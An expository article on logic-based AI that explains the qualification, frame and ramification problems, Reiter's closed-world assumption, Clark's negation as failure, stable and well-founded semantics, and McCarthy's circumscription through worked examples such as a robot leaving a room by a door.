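# The qualification problem and closed-world assumptions in logic-based AI

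## What a logical model of the world leaves unsaid

In logic-based artificial intelligence, a program's knowledge consists of sentences in a formal language that state which facts hold, which actions the program can take, and under what conditions each action works. The qualification problem is that nobody can list, or even think of, all the conditions under which a real action works. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and for decades a leading advocate of building it on logic, named the problem and introduced its standard example, which involves a boat.

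McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what a program would need to know about boats to solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The simplest rule is roughly that if things enter a boat at one point on the shore, someone propels it to another point, and the things get out, then they are at the second point. This rule is false of a rowboat that has a leak or no oars. Adding "no leak" and "has oars" as conditions fixes those cases, but a critic can then demand another exception. McCarthy's critic demanded one for a passing hawk that drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. One would like to write that a boat will carry people across a river "unless something prevents it", but McCarthy was not willing to fix in advance what might count as "something", so the program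 still had to prove, or at least conjecture, that nothing prevented the crossing on this occasion.

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy argued that fully representing the conditions for an action's success would require an impractical and implausible number of qualifications in the sentence describing it. A rowboat, for example, needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible with each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, because the program must establish it before using the boat, and anyone can still think of a missing requirement.

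Researchers use the term "precondition" both for a condition that makes an action possible and for one that lets it have its intended effect. An action can be possible and still fail to have that effect. In *Reasoning about Action*, Vo and Foo (2011) describe a shooter who fires at a victim wearing a bullet-proof jacket. The gun makes its noise and empties its cartridge, but the victim survives.

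### Too many conditions, and conditions nobody has thought of

Part of the problem is the number of conditions that even a simple action depends on. In *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith use the example of starting a car. The driver turns the key, but the car also needs fuel, a connected battery, intact wiring and (another of McCarthy's examples) no potato in the tailpipe. A mechanic could list all of these, but no driver checks them all before each trip, and a program that did would have little time for anything else. Ginsberg and Smith also consider a toy world of *n* blocks, in which a block cannot move to a spot that another block occupies. Each block has *n* − 1 forbidden spots, so a program that stores every obstacle separately needs about *n*² entries (90 for ten blocks and nearly a million for a thousand). They proposed storing one general constraint instead, that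 two objects cannot be in the same place. The program works out the result of a move as if nothing stood in the way, and rejects the move only if the result breaks the constraint.

The hawk poses a different problem, because checking the list faster doesn't help with a condition that nobody thought to put on it, and the program's language may have no word for that condition. Ginsberg and Smith's method helps with writing down and checking conditions, but they knowingly excluded those that the system's language cannot describe. Probabilities may not help either. McCarthy considered the suggestion that a program should treat a sea monster in the river as improbable. He answered that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before such possibilities occur to them, and usually never define a set of outcomes that includes the monster.

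### What follows from a list of sentences

A small example shows why classical logic copes badly with all this. A robot has to leave a room by a door. Its language has one name, *front*, for the front door, and two predicates, which are words for properties or relations: Unlocked, and Opens, which is true of a door that opens when the robot pushes it. A predicate applied to named things, with no variables, makes a ground fact, such as Unlocked(*front*). The robot also has one general rule:

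∀x (Unlocked(x) → Opens(x))

In words, any unlocked door opens when the robot pushes it.

An interpretation is a complete way the world could be, and it makes every sentence of the language either true or false. If only the front door exists, the robot's language allows four interpretations.

| Unlocked(*front*) | Opens(*front*) | Is the rule true? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes |
| true | false | no |
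| false | true | yes |
| false | false | yes |

The third line may look odd, but a locked door with a weak latch might give way, and the rule concerns unlocked doors only.

A theory is a set of sentences, and it entails a sentence if that sentence is true in every interpretation that makes the theory true. The rule alone does not entail Opens(*front*), because in the last line of the table the rule is true and the door stays shut. If the robot also has the fact Unlocked(*front*), only the first line makes both the rule and the fact true, so together they entail that the door opens. An inference is sound if its premises entail its conclusion. It is therefore sound to infer that the door opens from the rule and Unlocked(*front*), but not from the rule and the absence of any report of a lock, even though that second inference may be sensible. A sound inference guarantees a true conclusion only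 if its premises are true.

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new facts never cancel old conclusions. This is because adding a sentence within a fixed language can rule out interpretations but never restore one. As McCarthy argued, if B contains every sentence of A and perhaps more, then every interpretation that makes B true also makes A true, so B entails whatever A entails. Provability is monotonic too, since a proof from A is also a proof from B.

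In classical logic, adding sentences to a theory never removes a conclusion. Mathematicians want this property, but it causes trouble for a robot. Suppose the robot's theory says that unlocked doors open and that the front door is unlocked, and then somebody pushes a wedge under the door. The programmer adds a predicate Wedged, the fact Wedged(*front*), and a rule that wedged doors do not open. The theory now entails both that the door opens and that it does not, and an inconsistent classical theory entails every sentence. To fix this, the programmer has to rewrite the original rule to cover only doors that are unlocked and not wedged, then rewrite it again for a seized hinge or a sofa on the far side. After each rewrite, the robot must also prove that the newly listed obstacle is absent before it can conclude that the door opens.

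People expect an unlocked door to open, but drop that expectation when they see that it is wedged shut. This reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. Vo and Foo argue that the qualification problem requires it, because an agent with a finite theory must be able to retract its expectation when an unforeseen obstacle turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contrasts a mathematical proof, which must cover every contingency, with a trip to the airport, for which a reasonable traveller ignores earthquakes and meteor strikes. McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, is a rule for conjecturing that the only obstacles are those implied by the known facts.

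### Reading a missing fact

A logical model leaves out ordinary facts as well as preconditions, so a program needs a rule for treating facts it lacks. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two such rules. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats a basic fact as false if it cannot prove it from what it has stored. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that the program can neither prove nor disprove is unknown.

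*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), which tests whether language models keep open-world and closed-world readings apart, uses the record of a piece of software called Service F. A service may go into production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that Service F passed its unit tests but contains nothing about approval. On the open-world reading, nobody can tell from the record whether the service may go into production, so the right response is to ask. On the closed-world reading of the same wording, the service has no approval and may not go into production, so the right response is to refuse.

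The choice between a closed-world and an open-world reading depends on whether the record is complete, and the record itself need not contain that information. Reiter stated explicitly that the closed-world reading assumes total knowledge of the domain. It suits a register in which somebody enters every approval on the day of issue, but it gives wrong answers if the register runs a week behind.

The closed-world assumption can make a system cautious or reckless, depending on which facts its designer chose to store. Service F stays out of production because the register lists approvals and has none for it. Similarly, if a robot has a register of unlocked doors that omits the front door, it concludes that the door is not unlocked and has no reason to try it. If the register lists locked doors instead and still omits the front door, the robot concludes that the door is not locked. It has the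 same information about the front door in both designs, but in the second it heads for a door that may be locked.

The closed-world assumption is usually made together with two others. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, argued that a database is best understood as a logical theory that incorporates all three.

The unique names assumption is that different names denote different things. Classical logic does not include this assumption, and it can easily be false. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) gives the example of Madame Curie and Maria Sklodowska-Curie, who are the same person. Suppose the robot's register of locked doors contains *front*, and its map shows a door called *street exit* that is not in the register. Using closed-world reasoning, the robot concludes that the street exit is unlocked, even if it is the same door as *front* and therefore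 locked.

Domain closure is the assumption that only the named things exist. If the robot has names for two doors and knows that both are locked, domain closure lets it conclude that every door is locked. Without domain closure, the conclusion does not follow, because some interpretations contain a third door for which the robot has no name. The four-line table above relied on domain closure because it assumed that the front door was the only thing that existed. McCarthy made the same point with a puzzle-solver who is given the missionaries and cannibals problem and proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. Told that there is no bridge in the puzzle, he replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". He is right in classical logic, because the sentences of the puzzle do not entail that there is no bridge or helicopter. He then objects that the boat may leak, and the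 sentences do not entail that it is watertight either.

### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

Two other problems appear alongside the qualification problem throughout the literature on reasoning about action. The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged. For example, when the robot opens the door, the table stays where it was. The ramification problem is how to state concisely an action's indirect effects. When the robot goes into the corridor, for instance, the parcel it carries goes too. The qualification problem concerns what must hold for the action to be possible or to work, such as there being no wedge under the door.

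The frame problem is easiest to see by counting the sentences needed to describe an action. A fluent is a property or relation whose truth can change from one situation to the next. Vo and Foo observe that in a language with *n* fluents, a naive description of a single action takes about *n* sentences, most of which record that something did not change.

In practice, it is hard to separate unmet preconditions from indirect effects. Suppose a program contains only the rule that an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, and someone turns the key while a potato is in the tailpipe. The engine may fail to start because a clear tailpipe was an unmet precondition, or it may start and blow the potato out as an indirect effect. Ginsberg and Smith point out that both outcomes are consistent with the rule, so a programmer must specify which constraints can block each action.

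Vo and Foo observe that every solution to the frame problem within monotonic logic assumes that actions always succeed, which sets the qualification problem aside. McCarthy had hoped that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem. He suggested in 1977 that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, though he conceded that nobody had fully carried out the reduction.

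### Proofs about a world model

This matters for safety because a proof about how a machine will behave in its surroundings has to start from a world model, a formal description of the states that a part of the world can be in and how they change. McCarthy wrote in the same 1977 paper that proving an air traffic control system correct requires information about how the external world behaves, and that this information is less specific than a program.

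Suppose the robot's makers want to prove that it can get out of the room in a fire. The proof takes one step from the rule that unlocked doors open when the robot pushes them and the fact that the front door is unlocked, and a computer can check it. The proof is sound, but it covers only interpretations in which the rule holds, which excludes an unlocked door with a wedge under it. The makers could adopt a weaker rule, on which an unlocked door may or may not open. The model would then allow for the wedge, a seized hinge and obstacles nobody has thought of, but it would no longer follow that the robot can escape. A proof about a world model covers only what the model allows, so somebody has to examine the actual door to find out whether the model allows for everything that can happen to it.

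## The closed-world assumption and negation as failure

Raymond Reiter and Keith Clark published two ways to draw conclusions from missing facts in the same 1978 book, *Logic and Data Bases*. Reiter's closed-world assumption treats a fact as false if it cannot be proved from the database, while Clark's negation as failure lets a program treat a fact as false when its search for a proof fails. The two methods give the same answers on a plain list of facts, but they can disagree when the database also contains rules.

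### A table of teachers and students

Reiter introduced the closed-world assumption with a database of four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four facts about who teaches whom.

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| a | A |
| b | B |
| c | C |
| a | B |

He then posed the query "Who does not teach B?" Under the open-world assumption, the answer is the empty set, although most people reading the table would answer c and d. The table has no row in which c teaches B, but it doesn't rule that out, so whether c teaches B is unknown.

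Classical logic would give the expected answer only if the negative facts were stored too. There are twelve possible teacher-student pairs, so the four positive facts would need eight negative ones. In a realistic school with 100 teachers, 2,000 students and ten teachers per student, the imbalance grows to 20,000 positive facts and 180,000 negative ones.

Reiter proposed storing only the positive facts and treating every other pair as false. The answer to the query is then all the teachers except those who teach B, which is {a, b, c, d} minus {a, b}, or {c, d}. This works only with the total knowledge mentioned earlier, a condition Reiter thought most applications met. If nobody knew whether a teaches C, for instance, leaving out that row would imply that a does not.

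A database with general rules needs a more careful definition, because a fact can follow from the database without being stored in it. In Reiter's inventory example, one rule is that a company called Foobar supplies all widgets. No stored row pairs Foobar with the widget w₁, yet the rule proves that Foobar supplies it. Reiter therefore defined closure by what the database can prove. If DB is the database, and "ground atom" is another term for a ground fact such as Teach(c, B), the closure is

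DB ∪ {¬P(t) : P(t) is a ground atom that DB does not prove}

The closure is the database plus the negation of every ground atom that does not follow from the database. A closed-world answer is one that follows from the closure by ordinary logic. Nobody has to write out the added negations. Reiter showed that, as long as the closure is consistent, a program can find closed-world answers by working out what follows from the database alone and combining the results with set operations, like the subtraction above.

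### When closure contradicts the database

The closure makes every ground atom either true or false, so it can be inconsistent when the database contains a disjunction. Suppose DB consists of the single sentence P(a) ∨ P(b). DB proves neither P(a) nor P(b), so the closure adds both ¬P(a) and ¬P(b). Together these contradict P(a) ∨ P(b), so the closure is inconsistent and entails every sentence.

Ordinary information often has this form. Another of Reiter's databases covers four people, a, b, c and d, and two cities, with a rule that everyone is in one city or the other. It places a in the first city and b in the second, but does not locate c or d. The open-world answer to "Where is everybody?" includes the fact that c is in one of the two cities. Closing the database would add that c is in neither, which contradicts the rule.

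Reiter proved that closing a consistent Horn database never makes it inconsistent. In a Horn database, each clause has at most one unnegated atom. Facts are Horn clauses, and so are rules such as "if A and B, then C", which is equivalent to ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C, whose only unnegated atom is C. P(a) ∨ P(b) has two, so it is not a Horn clause. The theorem holds because a consistent Horn database has a smallest interpretation that satisfies it, in which the only true ground atoms are those that follow from the database. The negations added by closure are also true in that interpretation, so they cannot contradict the database.

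The theorem guarantees that the closure is consistent, but the closure may still be false. If the school secretary forgot to record that c teaches B, the table is still a Horn database and its closure is consistent, but the answer {c, d} is wrong, and no check of the logic would reveal the mistake.

Reiter also proved that removing every purely negative clause from a consistent Horn database leaves its closed-world answers unchanged. This has an awkward consequence for the robot from the previous section, which has to leave a room by the front door. The robot gives the same answer whether an inspector has found no wedge under the door and recorded ¬Wedged(*front*) or nobody has checked, because it already concludes from the lack of any report that there is no wedge.

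For databases with disjunctions, Jack Minker proposed a generalised closed-world assumption in 1982, which negates fewer atoms. As Brachman and Levesque (2005) formulate it, one may add ¬p only if, whenever the database entails p ∨ q₁ ∨ … ∨ qₙ, it also entails q₁ ∨ … ∨ qₙ. Suppose the database is P(a) ∨ P(b) and there is a third individual, c. Minker's rule adds ¬P(c), but leaves P(a) and P(b) open because the database entails neither one alone. The result is consistent whenever the database is, though some queries no longer have a definite answer.

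### Failing to find a proof

Reiter's definition depends on what a database cannot prove. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, note that it is in general undecidable whether a logic program proves a given atom, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Programmers were already using a more practical rule, which Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, trace to 1975 and Prolog, a logic programming language developed in Marseille. To establish "not P", a Prolog program tries to prove P, and if the attempt fails it continues as if P were false. The rule was useful but seemed unsound, because a program made up of facts and plain if-then rules never entails that anything is false.

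Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, found a theory in which the rule is sound. His version allows the conclusion "not P" only if every possible proof of P fails, and the search has to come to an end for the program to know this. Logicians call this finite failure. A short program for the robot shows how it works:

- opens if unlocked and not blocked
- blocked if wedged
- blocked if seized
- unlocked

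To determine whether the door opens, the program must prove "unlocked" and "not blocked". The first is a stored fact. For the second, the program separately tries to prove "blocked", which has only two rules. One requires "wedged" and the other requires "seized" (a seized hinge). No rule or fact supports either condition, so both rules fail. "Blocked" has then finitely failed, so "not blocked" succeeds and the program concludes that the door opens.

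Clark justified this step by reading the program as a set of complete definitions. His completion gathers all the rules for an atom and turns "if" into "if and only if". An atom with no rules or facts becomes false. The robot's program becomes

- opens ↔ unlocked ∧ ¬blocked
- blocked ↔ wedged ∨ seized
- unlocked ↔ true
- wedged ↔ false
- seized ↔ false

The completion entails that the door opens. Clark showed that any negative conclusion that negation as failure derives follows from the completion. Adding the fact "wedged" to the program changes the fourth line to "wedged ↔ true", and the new completion entails that the door is blocked and does not open. The reasoning is therefore nonmonotonic, even though each completion is a classical theory, because adding a fact replaces one of the old definitions.

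The completion also shows where this method runs into the qualification problem. The programmer wrote that wedges and seized hinges block doors, and both rules are true. The completion adds that nothing else blocks a door, which is false if a sofa is blocking it from the far side.

Apt and Bol distinguish between applying such a rule to complete information and using it to jump to conclusions from incomplete information. A railway timetable lists every connection, so the rule only saves the railway from listing the trains that do not run. The robot's list of obstacles is incomplete, so the robot is guessing when it concludes that the door is not blocked.

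Clark also restricted his rule to negated atoms without variables. Apt and Bol illustrate the reason with a program in which a number is positive if it is not zero, and 0 is zero. A Prolog system asked whether 1 is positive answers yes because it cannot prove that 1 is zero. If asked whether any number is positive, it looks for a number that is zero, finds 0, and answers no. They wrote in 1994 that most Prolog systems would give both answers.

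### Two programs on which Reiter and Clark disagree

The first program has a single rule, "p if p". Useful programs can contain longer versions of this loop. Suppose a robot's map shows two rooms with a door between them and no door to the rest of the building. The robot can reach either room if it can reach the other. Neither room can be proved reachable, so Reiter's closure correctly implies that both are unreachable. Clark's completion of "p if p" is p ↔ p, which is true whether or not p is. For the map, the completion allows an interpretation in which the robot can reach each room by way of the other.

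Proof search also has trouble with this program, because proving p requires first proving p. The search never ends, so p never finitely fails. A person can see that the search will never find a proof, but artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of an online AI textbook, points out that a sound procedure should still not conclude "not p", because the completion does not entail it.

The second program is "p if not q", with no rule for q. As a sentence of classical logic, it is equivalent to p ∨ q. Neither p nor q follows from it, so Reiter's closure adds both negations and becomes inconsistent. Clark's completion makes q false because q has no rule, and it turns the rule for p into p ↔ ¬q, so p is true.

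Clark's completion gives an answer here because it depends on the direction in which the programmer wrote the rule. In classical logic "p if not q" and "q if not p" are equivalent, but the completion of the first makes p true and q false, while the completion of the second makes q true and p false.

### Rules that loop through negation

Clark's method fails on "p if not p", because the completion is p ↔ ¬p, a contradiction. Denecker and colleagues describe an access-control policy that can produce such a loop by accident. The owner of a file can give other people access, and anyone with access can block anyone's access, but a block takes effect only if the person who issued it has access. If someone given access by the owner then blocks himself, that person has access exactly when he does not.

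A different loop, "p if not q" together with "q if not p", has a consistent completion, which entails that exactly one of p and q is true but not which one. Apt and Bol report that a program's completion is consistent if no predicate depends on itself through an odd number of negations. This explains the difference, because the first loop passes through one negation and the second through two.

Researchers have two standard ways of interpreting programs with loops like these. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), proposed stable models. ("Model" here has the logicians' sense of an interpretation that makes a theory true.) The method starts with a guess, a set M of ground atoms that might be the true ones, and tests it in three steps:

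1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not B" where B is in M, since the guess makes that condition false.
2. Delete all the remaining "not" conditions, since the guess makes them true.
3. Work out what the remaining rules, which no longer contain any negation, prove.

If the result is exactly M, then M is a stable model. Gelfond and Lifschitz describe it as a set of beliefs that a rational agent might hold given the program. Lifschitz writes in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that several researchers had the idea independently, including Kit Fine, who called such sets "felicitous models".

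The other approach is the well-founded semantics, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf set out in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (1991). It produces a single result but allows three truth values: true, false and undefined. One way to compute it repeats the same three steps, starting with the empty set as the guess and using each result as the next guess. The results alternate between a set that may be too large and a set that may be too small, and for a finite program both eventually stop changing. The atoms in the final small set are true, those outside the final large set are false, and the rest are undefined.

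Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, compares the two approaches on a program for a two-player game. A position is winning if there is a move from it to a position that is not winning. The only moves are from c to d, from a to b, and from b to a. After filling in the moves, three rules matter:

- win(c) if not win(d)
- win(a) if not win(b)
- win(b) if not win(a)

One guess at a stable model is {win(c), win(a)}. The third rule is deleted because win(a) is in the guess. The first two rules lose their conditions and prove win(c) and win(a), which is the original guess, so it is a stable model. By symmetry, {win(c), win(b)} is another. The guess {win(c)} fails because all three rules remain and also prove win(a) and win(b). No other guess works, so the program has two stable models, one in which a wins and one in which b wins.

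For the well-founded semantics, the empty guess leaves all three rules in place, and they prove win(a), win(b) and win(c). Guessing those three atoms next eliminates the second and third rules, and the remaining rule proves only win(c). Guessing {win(c)} gives the large set again, so the sequence keeps alternating between these two sets. The atom win(c) is true, win(d) is false, and win(a) and win(b) are undefined.

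The well-founded result fits the game better. A player at c wins by moving to d, which leaves the opponent with no move. Play from a or b alternates between those two positions forever, so nobody wins, but each stable model makes one of them a win. Gelfond and Lifschitz acknowledged that their reading of a similar game program assumed a game without loops.

The approaches treat the small programs in this section as follows.

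| Program | Reiter's closure | Clark's completion | Stable models | Well-founded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p if p | p false | p open | one, with p false | p false |
| p if not q | inconsistent | p true, q false | one, with p true and q false | p true, q false |
| p if not p | p true | inconsistent | none | p undefined |
| p if not q; q if not p | inconsistent | exactly one true | two, one with p true and one with q true | both undefined |

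Reiter's closure makes p true in the third row because "if not p, then p" is classically equivalent to p. If the well-founded semantics makes every atom true or false, its model is also the program's only stable model, as Gelfond and Lifschitz note.

The stable model and well-founded semantics differ in how much of a program a bad loop affects. If a program contains "p if not p" and nothing else proves p, the whole program has no stable model, even if its other rules are sensible. Brass (2022) explains in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases* that under the well-founded semantics, neither p nor "not p" is true, but unrelated atoms keep their values. This matters for programs like the file-access policy, where one person's odd request should not affect everyone else's access.

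### Default negation and explicit negation

Gelfond and Lifschitz originally used stable models to interpret only programs that had exactly one, but later researchers found a use for programs with several. In answer set programming, as *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2026) describes it, a programmer writes rules that describe a problem, and each stable model, or answer set, represents a solution. The pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" then offers a choice between p and q. Programmers also deliberately use odd loops to exclude unwanted solutions. The rule "f if bad and not f", where f appears nowhere else, rules out every answer set in which "bad" is true.

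In these programs, "not" can have two meanings, which may give the same output. Denecker and colleagues give the example of a man separated from his family after an earthquake, with the rule "unhappy if not safe", where "safe" means that his family is safe. The only stable model makes "unhappy" true. On one reading, he is unhappy because he does not know that his family is safe. On the other, he is unhappy because his family is not safe, since the program defines which facts hold and has no rule for "safe".

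Answer set programming uses a separate negation for each meaning. Default negation, written "not p", succeeds if the program provides no grounds for p. Explicit negation, written ¬p, requires the program to establish that p is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz added explicit negation in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (1991) because ordinary logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information.

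Denecker and colleagues discuss an example from Gelfond and Lifschitz about a school that awards scholarships. Students with high grades are eligible, as are minority students with fair grades. Students with neither high nor fair grades are ineligible. The school interviews any student whose eligibility it can neither prove nor disprove. It knows that Mary has high grades, that Brit belongs to a minority, and that David has fair grades and does not belong to a minority. Mary is therefore eligible. Brit gets an interview because her grades are missing, and David gets one because the rules do not cover his case. Under Reiter's closed-world assumption, Brit and David would be ineligible.

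With both negations available, a programmer can make the closed-world assumption separately for each predicate. For a register that lists every locked door, the rule is

¬Locked(x) if not Locked(x)

Under this rule, the program concludes that a door is not locked if it cannot derive that the door is locked. Without such a rule for Wedged, the robot treats it as unknown whether a door with no reported wedge is wedged. The assumption that the register is complete is now a line in the program, which a reviewer can question or delete.

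The programmer also has to choose which negation to use in each rule. If a rule lets the robot enter a corridor when "not fire" holds, the robot will go in even when the smoke detector is broken, because it has no evidence of a fire. If the rule requires ¬fire, the robot waits until something establishes that there is no fire. Requiring ¬blocked before the robot relies on a door would guard even against obstacles that nobody has listed. But then a rule or a sensor has to establish ¬blocked, and if that rule works from a list of known obstacles, the robot can again derive ¬blocked when an unlisted obstacle, such as the sofa, is in the way.

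Solvers for answer set programs, such as clingo and dlv, are mature, and people use them for tasks such as planning and scheduling. One team reported at LPNMR (2026), a conference on logic programming and nonmonotonic reasoning, that its improved encoding for clingcon, which extends clingo with numerical constraints, compared favourably with planners that use PDDL+, a language for planning problems with continuous change. Use outside the research community is still limited. The developers of a documentation tool presented at LPNMR attributed this partly to a historical lack of ordinary programming aids, such as code completion.

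Some researchers now use language models to write answer set programs. According to another LPNMR paper, translating ordinary language into these programs is still challenging, particularly preserving the meaning, and the best recent approaches rely on large models. Negation is an obvious source of errors. "Enter the corridor unless there is a fire" could become a rule with "not fire" or one with ¬fire, and the English sentence does not specify what the robot should do when its smoke detector is broken.

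## Circumscription and the assumption that nothing prevents an action

Circumscription is John McCarthy's rule for concluding that a predicate is true only of the things it must be true of, given the stated facts. Like Reiter's closed-world assumption, it draws negative conclusions from missing information, but it can also handle a sentence such as "A is a block or B is a block" and rule out things the program has no name for. McCarthy designed it for the qualification problem and introduced it in his 1980 paper with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

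### The solver who would not stick to the puzzle

Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries there. AI researchers usually described each state of the puzzle with three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings.

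McCarthy asked what justifies the step from the English wording to the three numbers. The numbers do not follow logically from the wording, even with ordinary knowledge about boats added. Once the poser rules out bridges, the solver who proposed one suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang onto the outside of the boat while two people row. After the exasperated poser tells him the standard solution and rules out leaks and missing oars, he suggests that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

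Whoever poses the puzzle could add that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy called this cheating, because people solve the puzzle without these additions. He suspected that the only way to word it without loopholes would be to spell out the three-number version in English. He wanted a rule of reasoning that would get from the ordinary wording to the three numbers, as common sense does.

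### The schema and two examples with blocks

Let T be a sentence containing the predicate P. Let Φ be any condition that the language can express, and let T(Φ) be the result of replacing P with Φ throughout T. To circumscribe P in T is to add every sentence of this form:

[T(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if Φ meets all the requirements that T places on P, and everything satisfying Φ also satisfies P, then everything satisfying P also satisfies Φ. This means that no condition strictly narrower than P meets those requirements.

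In McCarthy's simplest example, T is the sentence "A is a block, B is a block and C is a block". Let Φ(x) be "x is A, B or C". Then T(Φ) is trivially true, because A is A, B or C, and likewise for B and C. Everything satisfying Φ is a block, because T makes all three of them blocks. Both conditions of the schema hold, so

∀x (Block(x) → x = A ∨ x = B ∨ x = C)

Under circumscription, there are no blocks other than A, B and C, named or unnamed. Reiter's closure would rule out only other named blocks, unless one also assumed domain closure. If someone adds that D is a block, T(Φ) now requires D to be A, B or C. The old conclusion no longer follows, so the reasoning is nonmonotonic.

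Let T be "A is a block or B is a block", the kind of sentence that makes Reiter's closure inconsistent, and let Φ(x) be "x = A". Then T(Φ) is "A is A or B is A", which is true. The other condition, that everything identical to A is a block, means that A is a block. The schema therefore yields "if A is a block, it is the only block". Letting Φ(x) be "x = B" yields the same for B. By T, at least one of them is a block, so either A is the only block or B is.

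Circumscription does not determine whether A or B is the block. Doyle (1985), in *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*, pointed out that this gives two smallest conceptions of what the blocks are, although the informal idea of circumscription suggests a single one. The example also shows why the schema requires everything satisfying Φ to satisfy P, a condition that Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes suggested to McCarthy. Without it, the two substitutions would prove both that nothing except A is a block and that nothing except B is a block. If A and B are different things, there would then be no blocks, which contradicts T.

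### Minimal interpretations

The same idea can be described in terms of interpretations. One interpretation is smaller than another with respect to P if both contain the same things and they differ only in that P is false of one or more things in the first that it is true of in the second. An interpretation that makes T true is minimal if no smaller one also makes T true.

TU Dresden's lecture slides *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) illustrate this with a world of four objects, numbered 1 to 4. The name *a* refers to object 1 and *b* to object 2, and the theory is that *a* and *b* are blocks. An interpretation in which objects 1, 2 and 3 are blocks makes the theory true, but it is not minimal, because the theory would still be true if object 3 were not a block. The interpretation in which only objects 1 and 2 are blocks is minimal, because the theory requires both to be blocks.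 If the theory were "*a* is a block or *b* is a block", there would be two minimal interpretations, one in which only object 1 is a block and one in which only object 2 is.

McCarthy proved that every instance of the schema is true in every minimal interpretation. Suppose an instance were false in one of them. Then some Φ would meet the requirements T places on P, and everything satisfying Φ would satisfy P, but something satisfying P would not satisfy Φ. Shrinking P to the things that satisfy Φ would produce a smaller interpretation in which T is still true, so the original interpretation would not be minimal.

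Circumscription is sound for minimal interpretations, a weaker guarantee than soundness in classical logic. Its conclusions can be false in non-minimal interpretations that make the theory T true, and the real world may match one of those.

Some consistent theories have no minimal interpretation. Suppose a theory describes an endless queue, which has somebody in it and somebody else behind each person. The description still holds if any one person is removed, so there is always a smaller queue, and circumscribing "in the queue" can produce a contradiction. According to TU Dresden, this cannot happen if the theory contains only "for all" statements and never asserts that something exists.

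Computing with circumscription is also difficult. The schema covers only conditions that the language can express, so it can miss conclusions that are true in every minimal interpretation. Second-order logic includes these conclusions because it can quantify over all predicates. But *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) explains that no prover can then find every consequence, so practical methods handle special cases or rely on a person to guess the right Φ.

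### Making obstacles into things

The predicate to circumscribe for the qualification problem is "prevents". McCarthy admitted that his boat rule, which includes the condition "unless something prevents it", conveys no information if read literally, because it seems to mean only that the boat works unless it doesn't. The rule becomes useful when a program can conjecture that nothing prevents the crossing.

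He worked this out for a robot that moves blocks. Let s be a situation (the state of the world at some moment), let s′ be the situation after moving x onto y in s, and let o stand for any obstacle. His main rule is then

∀x ∀y ∀s [∀o ¬Prevents(o, move(x, y), s) → On(x, y, s′)]

If nothing prevents moving x onto y, x is on y after the move. Other rules specify the obstacles. An obstacle called NONBLOCK prevents the move if x or y is not a block, and one called COVERED prevents it if something is on top of either. If x is too heavy, its weight prevents the move.

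Suppose the program has to put block A on block C. It circumscribes Prevents in these rules, which limits the obstacles to those that follow from the rules. It then takes Φ to be a condition that nothing satisfies, meaning that there are no obstacles. This choice meets the requirements if A and C are blocks with nothing on top of them and A is not too heavy. In that case nothing prevents the move, and A ends up on C.

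The program still has to establish those facts, and it may need further conjectures to do so. It has recorded that A and C are blocks. If the only recorded stacking is A on top of B, circumscribing On lets it conclude that nothing is on top of A or C. If it has no information about A's weight, it can conjecture that A is not too heavy, because the facts don't imply that it is. McCarthy wrote that the truth of the result depends on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements.

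Circumscription removes the bridge because the puzzle never mentions one, but it keeps the oars, which the puzzle doesn't mention either. This is because McCarthy counted a lack of oars among the things that can prevent a crossing. The program minimises these obstacles, so it assumes that the oars are present.

A drawback is that the language must treat "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that can exist, like a boat or a river. McCarthy expected some philosophers and scientists to dislike this, and he challenged them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their favourite formalism without treating faults as things.

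### Abnormality and what may vary

A few years later, McCarthy found a more uniform way to write rules with exceptions. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy 1985, a draft of a paper published in 1986) uses a single predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". A typical rule is that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and circumscription makes Ab hold of as little as possible. Since everything is abnormal in some way, Ab applies to aspects of things. For example, a wedge makes a door abnormal in how it opens but not in how well it keeps out smoke.

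The robot that has to leave a room by the front door can use the same device. Only one aspect matters here, so Ab(x) can stand for "x is abnormal in how it opens". The theory is

- ∀x (Unlocked(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Opens(x))
- ∀x (Wedged(x) → Ab(x))
- ∀x (Wedged(x) → ¬Opens(x))
- Unlocked(*front*)

If the front door is the only thing that exists, four interpretations make this theory true.

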